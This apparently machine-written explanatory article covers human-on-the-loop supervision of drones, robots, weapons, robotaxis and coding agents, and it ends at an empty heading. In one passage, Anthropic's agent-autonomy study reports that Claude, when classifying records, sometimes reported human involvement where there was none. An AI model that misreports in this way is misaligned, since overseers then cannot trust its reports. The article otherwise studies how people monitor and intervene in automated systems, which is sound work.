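# Human-on-the-loop oversight: how people supervise many automated systems and when they intervene

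## What human-on-the-loop oversight means

In human-on-the-loop oversight, automated systems act on their own while a person supervises them and can step in. Organisations use it when one person supervises several systems and could not approve every action they take. The systems may be search drones, driverless taxis, delivery robots, or software agents that write code or place orders for someone. Human-on-the-loop oversight falls between two related arrangements, human-in-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. The three differ in what happens when the person does nothing.

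Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, illustrate human-on-the-loop oversight with a river rescue mission designed for DroneResponse, a system they were developing with emergency responders. Firefighters mark the stretch of river to search. Several drones take off, fly their search patterns and run their camera images through a vision model. When the model's confidence that there is a person in the water passes a set level on one drone, that drone raises an alert, begins tracking and streams video to the ground. The supervisor, called the "drone commander", looks at the images and confirms the sighting. The incident commander sends a boat, and the supervisor checks that the tracking drone has enough battery to stay before calling the others home. Normally, nobody steers a drone by hand during the mission. The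 example shows each decision and who makes it, but it is not evidence that the arrangement works, because it describes a design rather than an actual rescue.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which an automatic system senses, chooses an action, acts, and senses again. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines a person as in the loop when the system takes no action without that person's approval. The person is on the loop when the system acts independently but sends status updates and receives guidance, and out of the loop when the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial instruction. According to Hobbs and Li, in-the-loop approval works for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, while on-the-loop supervision suits work that may move faster than a person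 can decide. A system that cannot keep in regular contact with anyone may have to run with the person out of the loop.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turn such descriptions into a causal test based on whether the process can still produce its output without the person. If it cannot, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If it can, but the person is able to prevent, change or override the output, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch". The test settles some cases that ordinary usage leaves unclear. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even if the person signs everything without reading it. A supervisor who watches the river drones all afternoon without touching the controls is still on the loop, provided they would have stopped a bad action.

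The test applies to one action at a time, so a single machine can be in several modes at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for human confirmation before it changes lanes (in the loop), picks its own route unless someone overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could correct. A person has no real-time control over the braking, though they may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this kind of advance setting, and periodic review of logs, as looser forms of being on the loop. In the classical form, a person at a screen can intervene at once.

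The river drones mix modes in the same way. They search without asking, but a drone needs permission to start tracking a suspected victim and report it afterwards; otherwise it must request confirmation first. The boat crew moves only when the incident commander directs it. Other designers require approval at different points. In the search-and-rescue set-up of *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), the drones scan their own areas, but a human operator has to approve every suspected target because drones have difficulty recognising victims in the wild.

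Not everyone uses the terms this way. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies "human-in-the-loop" to software agents that make most routine decisions themselves and bring in a person for exceptions and high-risk cases. By Baum and Laux's test, only the decisions that wait for a person's answer are in the loop, and the routine ones are on the loop at most. The supervisor of a software agent is also very often its user. Agents ask their users for approval as they work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it.

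The distinction matters in practice because many organisations expect to move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that in-the-loop is today's default, and many expected a gradual shift as confidence grows. The exception was a defence-surveillance case, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out the move however capable the technology becomes.

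### Supervisory control

Engineers have written about human-on-the-loop oversight since the 1960s under the name supervisory control, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still explains it in those terms. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives a strict definition in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop itself through its own sensors and effectors. The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn general directions into detailed action and report back in summary. Because the staff handle the details, one supervisor can have many subordinates. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*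 applies this to one command station and many remote robots. Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise without their performance falling below a set standard.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five tasks:

- Planning is deciding what to hand to the computer and when to shut it down. On the river, this means which stretch to search and with how many drones.
- Instructing is putting the plan into the computer, so that each drone has its route.
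- Monitoring is watching normal operation and making small adjustments, such as slowing a drone over a tangle of tree roots.
- Intervening is breaking into the automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to handle an emergency by hand.
- Learning is using the experience to plan better. A "victim" that turned out to be a log can go into the vision model's next round of training.

The tasks form nested cycles. In the shortest, the supervisor alternates rapidly between monitoring and adjusting. In a somewhat longer cycle, the supervisor intervenes and then gives new instructions. In the slowest, the supervisor uses what they have learned in planning, often between missions. Sheridan and Hennessy use "intervening" only for when the supervisor breaks into the loop. A broader definition, which suits drones and software agents better, counts any act by which the supervisor changes what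 a system does, including small adjustments.

They acknowledged that the supervisor of a complex, semi-automatic system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, which is still true. The system should therefore provide only the information needed for a decision, alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and suggest possible actions. Supervision in this scheme is intermittent, so at any given moment nobody is watching most of the drones over the river.

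### Acting on approval, acting unless vetoed

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) replaced the choice between automated and not automated with a scale of ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it. Levels 5 and 6 matter most for oversight. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. This is an approval gate, a point chosen in advance at which the system must stop until a person agrees. At level 6, in a later wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". That restricted time is a veto window.

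An approval gate and a veto window are one step apart on the scale. Baum and Laux object that this step hides a change in kind, because the person goes from being a gate to being a switch, and the difference shows when nobody answers. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a shape under the far bank, and the drone proposes to leave its search line and track it. With an approval gate, the drone waits if its supervisor is busy with another drone, and a real victim may drift out of view. With a ten-second veto window, the drone goes ahead if the supervisor doesn't answer, so it may end up tracking a tree trunk while part of the river goes unsearched. The silence is also hard to interpret afterwards, because the log looks the same whether the supervisor agreed or never saw the message. Which arrangement is better depends on which mistake is worse. The argument for acting first seems strong when tracking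 a possible drowning victim, but it is much weaker for an action nobody can undo.

### Who starts an intervention, and what sets it off

Agrawal and colleagues describe four kinds of intervention. The supervisor can supply information. For example, drowning victims tend to catch in "strainers", places where something obstructs the current, and a firefighter who sees one may tell the drones, which then decide how to change their flight plans. The supervisor can give feedback by confirming or rejecting a sighting, or by asking for pictures from another height. The supervisor can also give a command, such as to fly to a point and check a report from social media, to stop tracking, or to come home. Finally, the supervisor can change a permission. For instance, if the weather is unlike anything its vision model was trained on, the supervisor can require a drone to get confirmation before tracking.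 A command takes one decision away from the drone, but a changed permission governs every later decision of that type, so it is probably the most powerful of the four and also the easiest to forget.

The initiator of an intervention can be the system, a separate rule or monitor, or the supervisor. Agrawal and colleagues ask designers to consider whether the drone requests the human's feedback or command, a specific event triggers it, or the human offers it from general awareness of the mission.

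The rule or monitor is the least familiar of these. Hobbs and Li describe an aerospace version called run time assurance, in which a program simple enough for engineers to understand fully checks a complex controller's output and alters it when necessary to stay within safety limits. Their example is Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system that entered the US F-16 fleet in 2014. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li report that it had saved 13 pilots. Here the monitor corrects a human pilot, which reverses the roles in the river example. But the same design can also serve as an automatic monitor between a drone's planning software and its motors, where it can block an action or alert the supervisor.

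A trigger is the event or condition that sets off an intervention. There are four kinds: an emergency, such as a malfunction in flight; a request for help, as when a drone asks a person to judge something its camera has found half hidden by branches; a crossed limit; and a disagreement with the system's plan. A single incident can involve both of the last two. For example, when the battery of the drone tracking the victim falls below its limit, DroneResponse raises an alert and eventually sends the drone home. Returning home is its safe fallback, the action a system takes by itself when no person answers. The supervisor may disagree with the plan even though nothing has failed. They may forbid the return because no other drone is near, or, if the drones have begun selecting a replacement among themselves, suspend the selection and assign a different drone.

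A supervisor needs to know what a plan is and the reasons for it in order to disagree with it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore want each drone to be able to explain a decision on request by giving the information it had, the decision it made and a rationale that a person can follow. A supervisor who finds the rationale unsound can watch that drone more closely, temporarily lower its autonomy, or have the vision model retrained for later missions.

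### The time condition

Every real-time intervention follows the same steps. A sign of trouble appears, and the supervisor notices it, understands it and decides what to do. The command then reaches the machine and takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models oversight as a similar cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and lists the conditions each part requires. The relevant cue must be available in time, and the person must be able to pick it out and interpret it correctly. The person also needs the authority and skill to act, and the action must be possible in the circumstances. These conditions draw on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

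If the clock starts when the trouble starts, the intervention succeeds only when

*time for the sign to appear + to notice + to understand + to decide + for the command to arrive + for it to take effect < time to harm.*

In an invented example, a drone flying at 5 metres a second loses its satellite fix and heads for a bridge 50 metres away, which it will reach in 10 seconds. The alert appears after 2 seconds. The supervisor, who is watching another drone's video, takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 3 to understand it and 1 to decide what to do. The command takes half a second to arrive, and the drone needs another 1.5 seconds to stop. The total is 11 seconds, so the drone hits the bridge even though no single step was slow. At half the speed, it would have taken 20 seconds to reach the bridge, leaving enough time to stop it. Designers can increase the time before harm occurs or reduce the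 time needed to intervene, and slowing the machine is often easier than getting the supervisor to respond faster.

Nuclear regulators have made the condition stricter. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility And Reliability Of Operator Manual Actions*, which appeared in draft in 2006, covers plant staff who must operate equipment by hand during a fire. It measures the available time from the cue to the harm, so any delay before the cue leaves less time to act. It then divides the operator's part of that time into diagnosis and implementation. Its most useful distinction is between feasible and reliable actions. An operator who succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can do it consistently within the available time, under somewhat varying conditions. The regulator also wants extra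 time beyond what a drill takes, because no drill reproduces every condition of a real fire.

By that standard, one demonstration in which a supervisor stops a drone short of the bridge is little evidence that supervisors can reliably intervene in time. With several drones in the air, an alert from one may have to wait until the supervisor has finished with another. That wait counts toward the total response time, as does any extra time the supervisor takes to notice a problem after a long quiet period. If the total regularly exceeds the time to harm, then for that action the supervisor, like the person in Baum and Laux's braking car, can change the settings beforehand but can't correct the event.

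### Four views of where the person belongs

Which failure matters most depends on who or what initiates an intervention. A supervisor may miss a problem, a system may fail to detect that it needs help, and a rule may not cover a situation its writer didn't foresee. One approach relies on a supervisor who watches the systems as they work and can stop any of them at any time. Another leaves the systems alone until they request help, so that limited human attention goes where it is known to be needed. Those who doubt both methods prefer approval gates and automatic monitors fixed in advance. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* takes a similar approach, making human involvement a separate component of the system. The most pessimistic view, summed up by the title of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is that supervisors cannot do the job these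 arrangements give them.

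## The case for a person who watches and can stop the system

Some errors trigger neither a request for help from the system nor an alert from an automatic monitor. In the river rescue, suppose someone enters the wrong starting point and the drones search upstream of where the victim fell in. Every drone is on its route with a healthy battery and a working camera, and its vision model correctly finds nobody in the water. A supervisor who has heard over the radio where the victim went in can see the mistake on the map and send the drones downstream.

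The main argument for letting the supervisor start interventions is that they can catch errors the system doesn't flag. This depends on the supervisor knowing something the system doesn't, or judging the same evidence differently. Suppose a group of drones searching for victims along a river makes 100 errors and flags 80 of them. A supervisor who only answers requests can correct at most 80. One who also watches, and notices half of the other 20, can correct 10 more. But half is optimistic if fog hides a victim from the camera, because a person watching the same video will probably miss the victim too. A radio, a weather report or a firefighter's knowledge of the river would help the supervisor more than a view of the same video.

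Watching is also faster than approving, because an approval gate delays every action, while a watching supervisor delays only the actions they stop. As the system becomes more reliable, more of the approval time is spent on actions that were fine anyway, and people who see many approval prompts may start to accept them without reading. A supervisor can also stop a plan that has become wrong without anyone making an error. For example, drones looking for a missing person will keep searching after the person phones home unless someone stops them.

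### Management by exception

Engineers call this management by exception, meaning that the system carries out its decisions unless the supervisor steps in. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) contrasts it with management by consent, using the example of software that looks for abnormal readings from an aircraft. Under consent, the software picks out some readings and the user approves or dismisses each alert. Under exception, the software decides which readings are concerning, and the user has a limited time to dismiss its alerts. Here the approval gate and the veto window apply to noticing a problem rather than acting on it.

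The supervisor starts from a shared display of all the systems. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a review of US Air Force Research Laboratory experiments, describes a prototype for four drones. Bars at the top of a timeline window represent the surveillance missions to be flown, and below them each drone has a coloured bar with symbols for its status and events. The supervisor scans the bars for anything that doesn't fit the plan, then selects the affected drone and inspects its route and camera picture. If something is wrong, the supervisor can send the drone back to base for fuel or drag a mission onto another drone's bar. The supervisor then checks that the change took effect and resumes scanning.

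Selecting one drone takes longer than it seems because the supervisor has to work out what its camera is looking at. In one of the experiments, the display either cut straight to the second drone's camera or moved there through an animation that pulled back to a view from about 12,000 feet and then descended. The fully automatic animation took 7.5 seconds. Animated transitions helped people decide where to point the camera next, and the results favoured letting the operator control the high view. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable in a search, but 7.5 seconds would use up most of the 10 seconds available for the drone heading for the bridge in the earlier example.

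Redirecting a drone takes time too. Operators using an experimental control that let them bend a line on the map into a new flight path could usually set a complex path in under a minute. Though quick for rerouting, that is far too slow for an emergency, so a supervisor also needs a simple command to stop or hold.

The same research programme found a problem with management by exception. In one experiment, people took longer to complete a routing task when automation was high, because they spent time checking an imperfect aid. In another, people using highly automated routing missed an error that came after a run of reliable trials. Supervisors lose much of the speed of automation if they check everything, but they can't catch errors if they stop checking. Giving people more initiative may help a little. Participants were slightly better at spotting changes when they chose the level of automation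 themselves than when software chose it, although they were slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating keeps people alert.

### What supervisors need in order to watch

In 2012, Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles, most of whom had flown them, operated their sensors or commanded their missions. Six helped define the work, which the researchers divided into monitoring, detecting problems, assessing them and deciding what to do. Thirteen from a commercial drone company then rated how automated each task is now and should be in about 20 years, on a five-point scale from fully human to fully autonomous. Eight Air Force trainers reviewed what information an anomaly detector should take in and show its supervisor.

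The 13 raters classed the vast majority of current tasks as done entirely by people. They expected automation to take over much of the detecting and assessing, but expected people to be more involved in choosing a course of action, in the mission commander's work and in critical events. This is weak evidence that people must keep those decisions, because the interviewers had told the raters beforehand that a human supervisor would always be critical. Cook and Smallman also acknowledge that current operators have little experience of the automation they were asked to imagine.

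The experts' comments about existing displays are more convincing because they came from experience. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, receive an alert when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. The aircraft may be temporarily prioritizing speed over altitude, in which case it will correct itself, or a lever in the ground station may be in the wrong position, in which case it will not. The alert is the same in both cases, so the pilot has to search other displays to find the cause. Operators also wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers to see whether a reading had changed. One trainer said it felt as though 90% of training went into such workarounds.

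Cook and Smallman conclude that supervisors need to see a reading drift away from normal before it becomes a serious problem, which they call proactive monitoring. Supervisors have the most to gain from watching in this way, because someone who sees oil pressure falling can start diagnosing the fault before any alarm sounds. The trainers they interviewed wanted to see the type and severity of an anomaly at once, but were willing to look up details such as its exact duration. Supervisors must also be able to tell whether the anomaly detector is working. Sensitive detectors on several vehicles could produce more alerts than one person can handle. The interviews did not measure how many more problems a better display would help supervisors catch.

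### Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

The argument from speed is strongest in air and missile defence. In another invented example, ten missiles are 60 seconds from a ship, and the crew needs 10 seconds to approve each shot. The crew can approve six shots at most, even if the interceptors take no time to fly. A system that fires without waiting for approval can engage all ten missiles while the crew looks for any target the system should not be attacking.

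The U.S. Department of Defense governs such weapons under its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that can pick out and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The category takes in "operator-supervised" weapons, which operators can override but which need no further input to choose and attack a target. The department's 2012 version used the term "human-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, noted that the revision dropped "human" before "operator" but otherwise preserved the 2012 definition.

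The directive's approval rules show the reason for this design. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases or vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave little time to respond or involve many weapons at once. They may select only materiel targets, such as missiles, not people. The 2023 text also exempts such weapons when they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where protecting a crew is no longer a justification.

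The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions off. The system's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite a human-in-the-loop rule that does not exist.

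An override doesn't give the crew more time, however. In the invented attack, they have less than a minute to recognise that one of the ten "missiles" is a friendly aircraft. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft with crews at their consoles. Some militaries therefore use less autonomy than a weapon offers. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still decides whether the drone attacks, which puts that person in the loop. These categories may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year.

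### How people supervise a coding agent

Far more people supervise software agents than missile batteries, and the companies that make the agents can record what happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first contains whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, including the points where users stepped in. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, made by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, Anthropic had its model Claude, rather than researchers, read and classify the records.

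Claude Code users must approve each action by default, but they can switch to full auto-approval and watch the agent work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

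Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise but do it differently, approving less and intervening when something needs redirecting. Its data on the reasons for stopping come from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why people interrupt Claude | Share | Why Claude stops itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
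| Claude is slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They have enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They want to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The most common reason for interrupting fits the case for a watching supervisor, because the user knows something the agent doesn't or has seen it go wrong. Changed requirements fit too, since the agent couldn't have known about them. But the middle three reasons, which add up to 31%, give little evidence of whether anyone caught an error. For example, a user who takes over to test the program by hand may be happy with the agent's work.

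Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

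The data on customers' agents are less reassuring, because Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because its checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many tool calls.

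All the records come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and the findings on interruptions come from a product used overwhelmingly for software. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal or medical judgment may take as much expertise as making it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It cites the study in arguing against rules requiring people to approve every action, and says policy should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively.

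### Do experienced users supervise better?

The figures are evidence against the simplest worry, that people stop paying attention as they gain experience with an agent. Showing that they supervise well is much harder. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may take on more challenging tasks, which need more human input. If so, the interruption rate could rise even if users are no better at spotting errors.

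Fewer earlier checks could also lead to more interruptions. Suppose that in 100 turns, a new user refuses six actions at the approval prompt and interrupts five turns, making 11 corrections. An experienced user who has turned most prompts off refuses one action and interrupts nine turns, making 10. Interruptions have nearly doubled, but total corrections have fallen slightly, and some now come after the agent has begun doing the wrong thing. Mistakes in code are often easy to reverse, but a sent email is hard to take back.

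Auto-approval and interruptions both rise with experience, but they may not rise in the same sessions, so this doesn't show that people interrupt more when auto-approval is on. The most experienced group is also unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool had probably left by then. Temperament may matter as well as skill. In one of Ruff and Calhoun's experiments, highly extraverted participants tended to choose the automation level at which the system acted unless they vetoed it. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from people discovering the setting.

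The number of times people intervene is weak evidence of how well they supervise an agent. According to Anthropic's figures for its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic presents the fall as good news, and it may well be, since a better agent can need fewer interventions. But a better supervisor can also intervene more often, so the count doesn't show how many errors the person watching missed. A direct test would plant known errors in an agent's work, give new and experienced users the same tasks, and count how many errors each group stopped before they did damage.

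## The case for waiting until the system asks

A supervisor who checks ten search drones in turn spends most of the time looking at drones that are doing fine. Suppose each drone needs 30 seconds of help once every 20 minutes, at an unpredictable moment. The supervisor looks at each drone for 2 minutes in every 20, so when one needs help, there is a 90% chance that the supervisor is looking at another. If the drones request help instead, answering all ten takes 5 minutes in 20. That leaves 15 minutes for planning the search, talking to the boat crew or helping more drones.

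The main argument for letting the system start the intervention is that one person can supervise many systems by attending only to those that request help. This depends on each system detecting when it needs help, because the supervisor won't attend to a drone that sends no request. A request may also draw on information that a watching supervisor lacks. For example, two of a drone's sensors may give conflicting readings about whether a branch blocks its path, while the video on the supervisor's screen looks clear.

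Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends driverless cars' requests for help by considering the alternatives. A car that can't interpret a row of knocked-over traffic cones and can't ask for help may stop and block the road, or drive on with too much confidence. Miller adds that taxi drivers radio their dispatchers about ambiguous situations, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a dispatcher can also call a driver who hasn't asked for help.

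### Robots that put questions to people

The idea comes from research on remotely operated robots. In *Collaborative Control*, Fong (1999) proposed that a robot should work as a peer and make requests of its operator. The robot would treat the person as an "imprecise, limited source of information", much like any other unreliable part of the system.

Fong, Thorpe and Baur argue in *Robot as Partner* that supervisory control goes wrong when the person fails to recognise that the robot is unsuited to the situation, because a robot in difficulty can then only stop or carry on badly. They describe a robot whose range sensors give conflicting information about an obstacle ahead. It could wait, perhaps indefinitely, for the path to clear, use time and power on a detour, or drive through and risk damage. Collaborative control adds the option of sending a person a camera image and asking what to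 do.

In a test described in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur put a cardboard cat in a robot's way. The robot's sonar detected an obstacle, and the robot stopped and sent the operator a picture with the question "Can I drive through?" The operator answered yes, and the robot went on.

Because the operator may be busy or mistaken, the robot must be able to keep itself safe without an answer. The system must also choose which question to ask first, so in this design each question has a priority, an expiry time, and ratings for how accurate and how expert the answer needs to be. A program holds the questions until the operator is free, discards any that have expired, filters out those unsuited to that operator, and shows the most urgent one left. After a stop for collision danger, the question of whether to disable the safeguards has an accuracy rating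 of 100, the highest, while a request to come over and help with stalled motors has a rating of zero.

Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control*, tested their system with one operator and two robots. In an indoor surveillance test, a robot that detected movement sent the operator an image, asked whether it showed an intruder and offered to follow. The robot waited for confirmation, but Fong and colleagues suggest that if no answer came after some time, it could start following until the person told it to stop. The operator would then have a chance to veto the action instead of having to approve it first. They also note that if one robot occupies the operator for long, the others will need more autonomy or will stand idle waiting for answers.

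*Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) gives less encouraging evidence on how people cope with a robot's questions. Eight volunteers each spent about an hour driving a robot around a cluttered laboratory. Novices said the questions helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts found that the questions kept them aware of what the system was doing, but they grew tired of answering. The robot repeated a question about low power whenever its battery voltage fluctuated, which one volunteer compared to spam. When the robot asked for a new temperature limit, two volunteers set it as high as they could to avoid another interruption. Such an answer may be worse than none, because the robot acts on it as if it were a judgement about temperature.

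Some volunteers were concentrating so hard on driving that they missed questions. One never questioned the robot because he expected it to raise anything important, a habit that request-based systems encourage. The study did not measure whether the questions improved performance, and Fong and colleagues leave open whether one person could help many robots individually. Their work shows how to build such a system, but a study of two robots is weak evidence about a fleet.

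### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Companies that run driverless vehicles now use the same idea on public roads, and they too have to plan for requests that nobody answers. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck will use a safe fallback, such as pulling off the freeway. The document is Aurora's reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, which six other companies also answered.

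*Fleet response* (2024), published by Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo, gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The driving system cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it asks a remote assistance agent. The agent sees live feeds from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the feeds to see what led up to the question.

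The agent may only need to confirm which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The driving system then compares the advice with its own information and accepts or rejects it. In its reply to Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. But this check can fail. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office.

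The driving system stays in control while it waits. According to Waymo's reply, the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The system may send requests early as a precaution, and Waymo says it sends them even when it could confidently proceed. The traffic may also often change before an agent can respond. Waymo keeps the number of requests confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which is more common.

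Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. After answering a request, an agent returns to a general pool, and the next request can come from any car, provided Waymo has certified the agent for that type of question. This makes the work easier to share. A tired agent can log out, and the software gives the next task to someone else, whereas a supervisor watching ten drones has to hand over everything they know about all ten. However, the agent starts each request knowing nothing about the car's journey so far.

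### When a question is not enough

Waymo has a separate group, the Event Response Team, for problems that agents cannot solve by answering a question. Its members are the most experienced agents, and all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to riders and police, collect data for reports to regulators and arrange towing. After a crash, an alert should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds so they can confirm what happened, but Waymo designed the car to pull over whether or not they do.

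The team also has the only tool for moving a car remotely. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained team member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it has left the lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that nobody had used the tool outside training.

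An incident in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026 showed the limits of these arrangements. A Waymo car attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting stopped sideways in the road and blocked an ambulance, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff and got in after about 30 seconds. With their help, he took nearly another minute to switch off the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. The episode lasted under three minutes, and police said it had no serious consequences because the ambulance found another route.

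The officer started this intervention, not the car or an agent. Waymo had prepared for that by putting the code on the car and training emergency services to use it. A service that waits for its vehicles to request help also needs a quick way for people at the scene to start an intervention, since they may see that a car is blocking an ambulance before the driving system determines what to do. Even so, three minutes is a long time in an emergency, and most of the delay came after the officer arrived.

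### Waymo's staffing and delays

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in two cities in the Philippines. Each week, the cars gave over 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles.

That comes to roughly 43 vehicles per agent, but the ratio means little without the number and duration of requests. It may also be out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. That figure and February's 70 agents don't give a reliable new ratio, because Waymo expected to change its staffing as the fleet grew and the cars needed help less often per mile.

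Messages took a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the American centres, and 250 milliseconds for agents abroad. The full wait, including the time the agent needs to look at the scene and respond, averages what Waymo calls "a matter of seconds". If messages take equally long in both directions, using an agent abroad adds 0.2 seconds to the round trip, which is probably much less than the difference in response time between a quick agent and a slow one.

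A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second, so an agent in either country would be too slow to help it avoid a collision. Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the driving system for this reason. The medians also don't show how slow the worst connections are. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, usually has a delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds, but Markey's office puts its worst case at 500 milliseconds.

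### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla, which has run a driverless taxi service in Austin since June 2025, also waits for requests. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, its remote staff watch a queue of requests from cars and riders, and can connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. But they have more power once connected. They can change the car's path or destination, nudge it forwards or backwards, restart its systems and, as a last resort, drive it.

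Staff can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less and the driving system grants them access. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that staff can move a car stuck in a bad position without waiting for emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it. This might have helped with a car blocking an ambulance, if someone had connected to it quickly enough.

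Network delay matters much more for this kind of intervention. When a Waymo agent's advice arrives late, the driving system can reject it, but a remote driver's steering has to fit where the car is now. At 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that research cited by Markey's office suggests can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla checks the connection quality first and limits speed and acceleration, but it did not give Markey its delay figures. Waymo rules out remote driving partly because it is sensitive to delay. Tesla's approach recovers more stranded cars remotely but relies on the connection during the manoeuvre.

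### Does a request-only service count as on-the-loop oversight?

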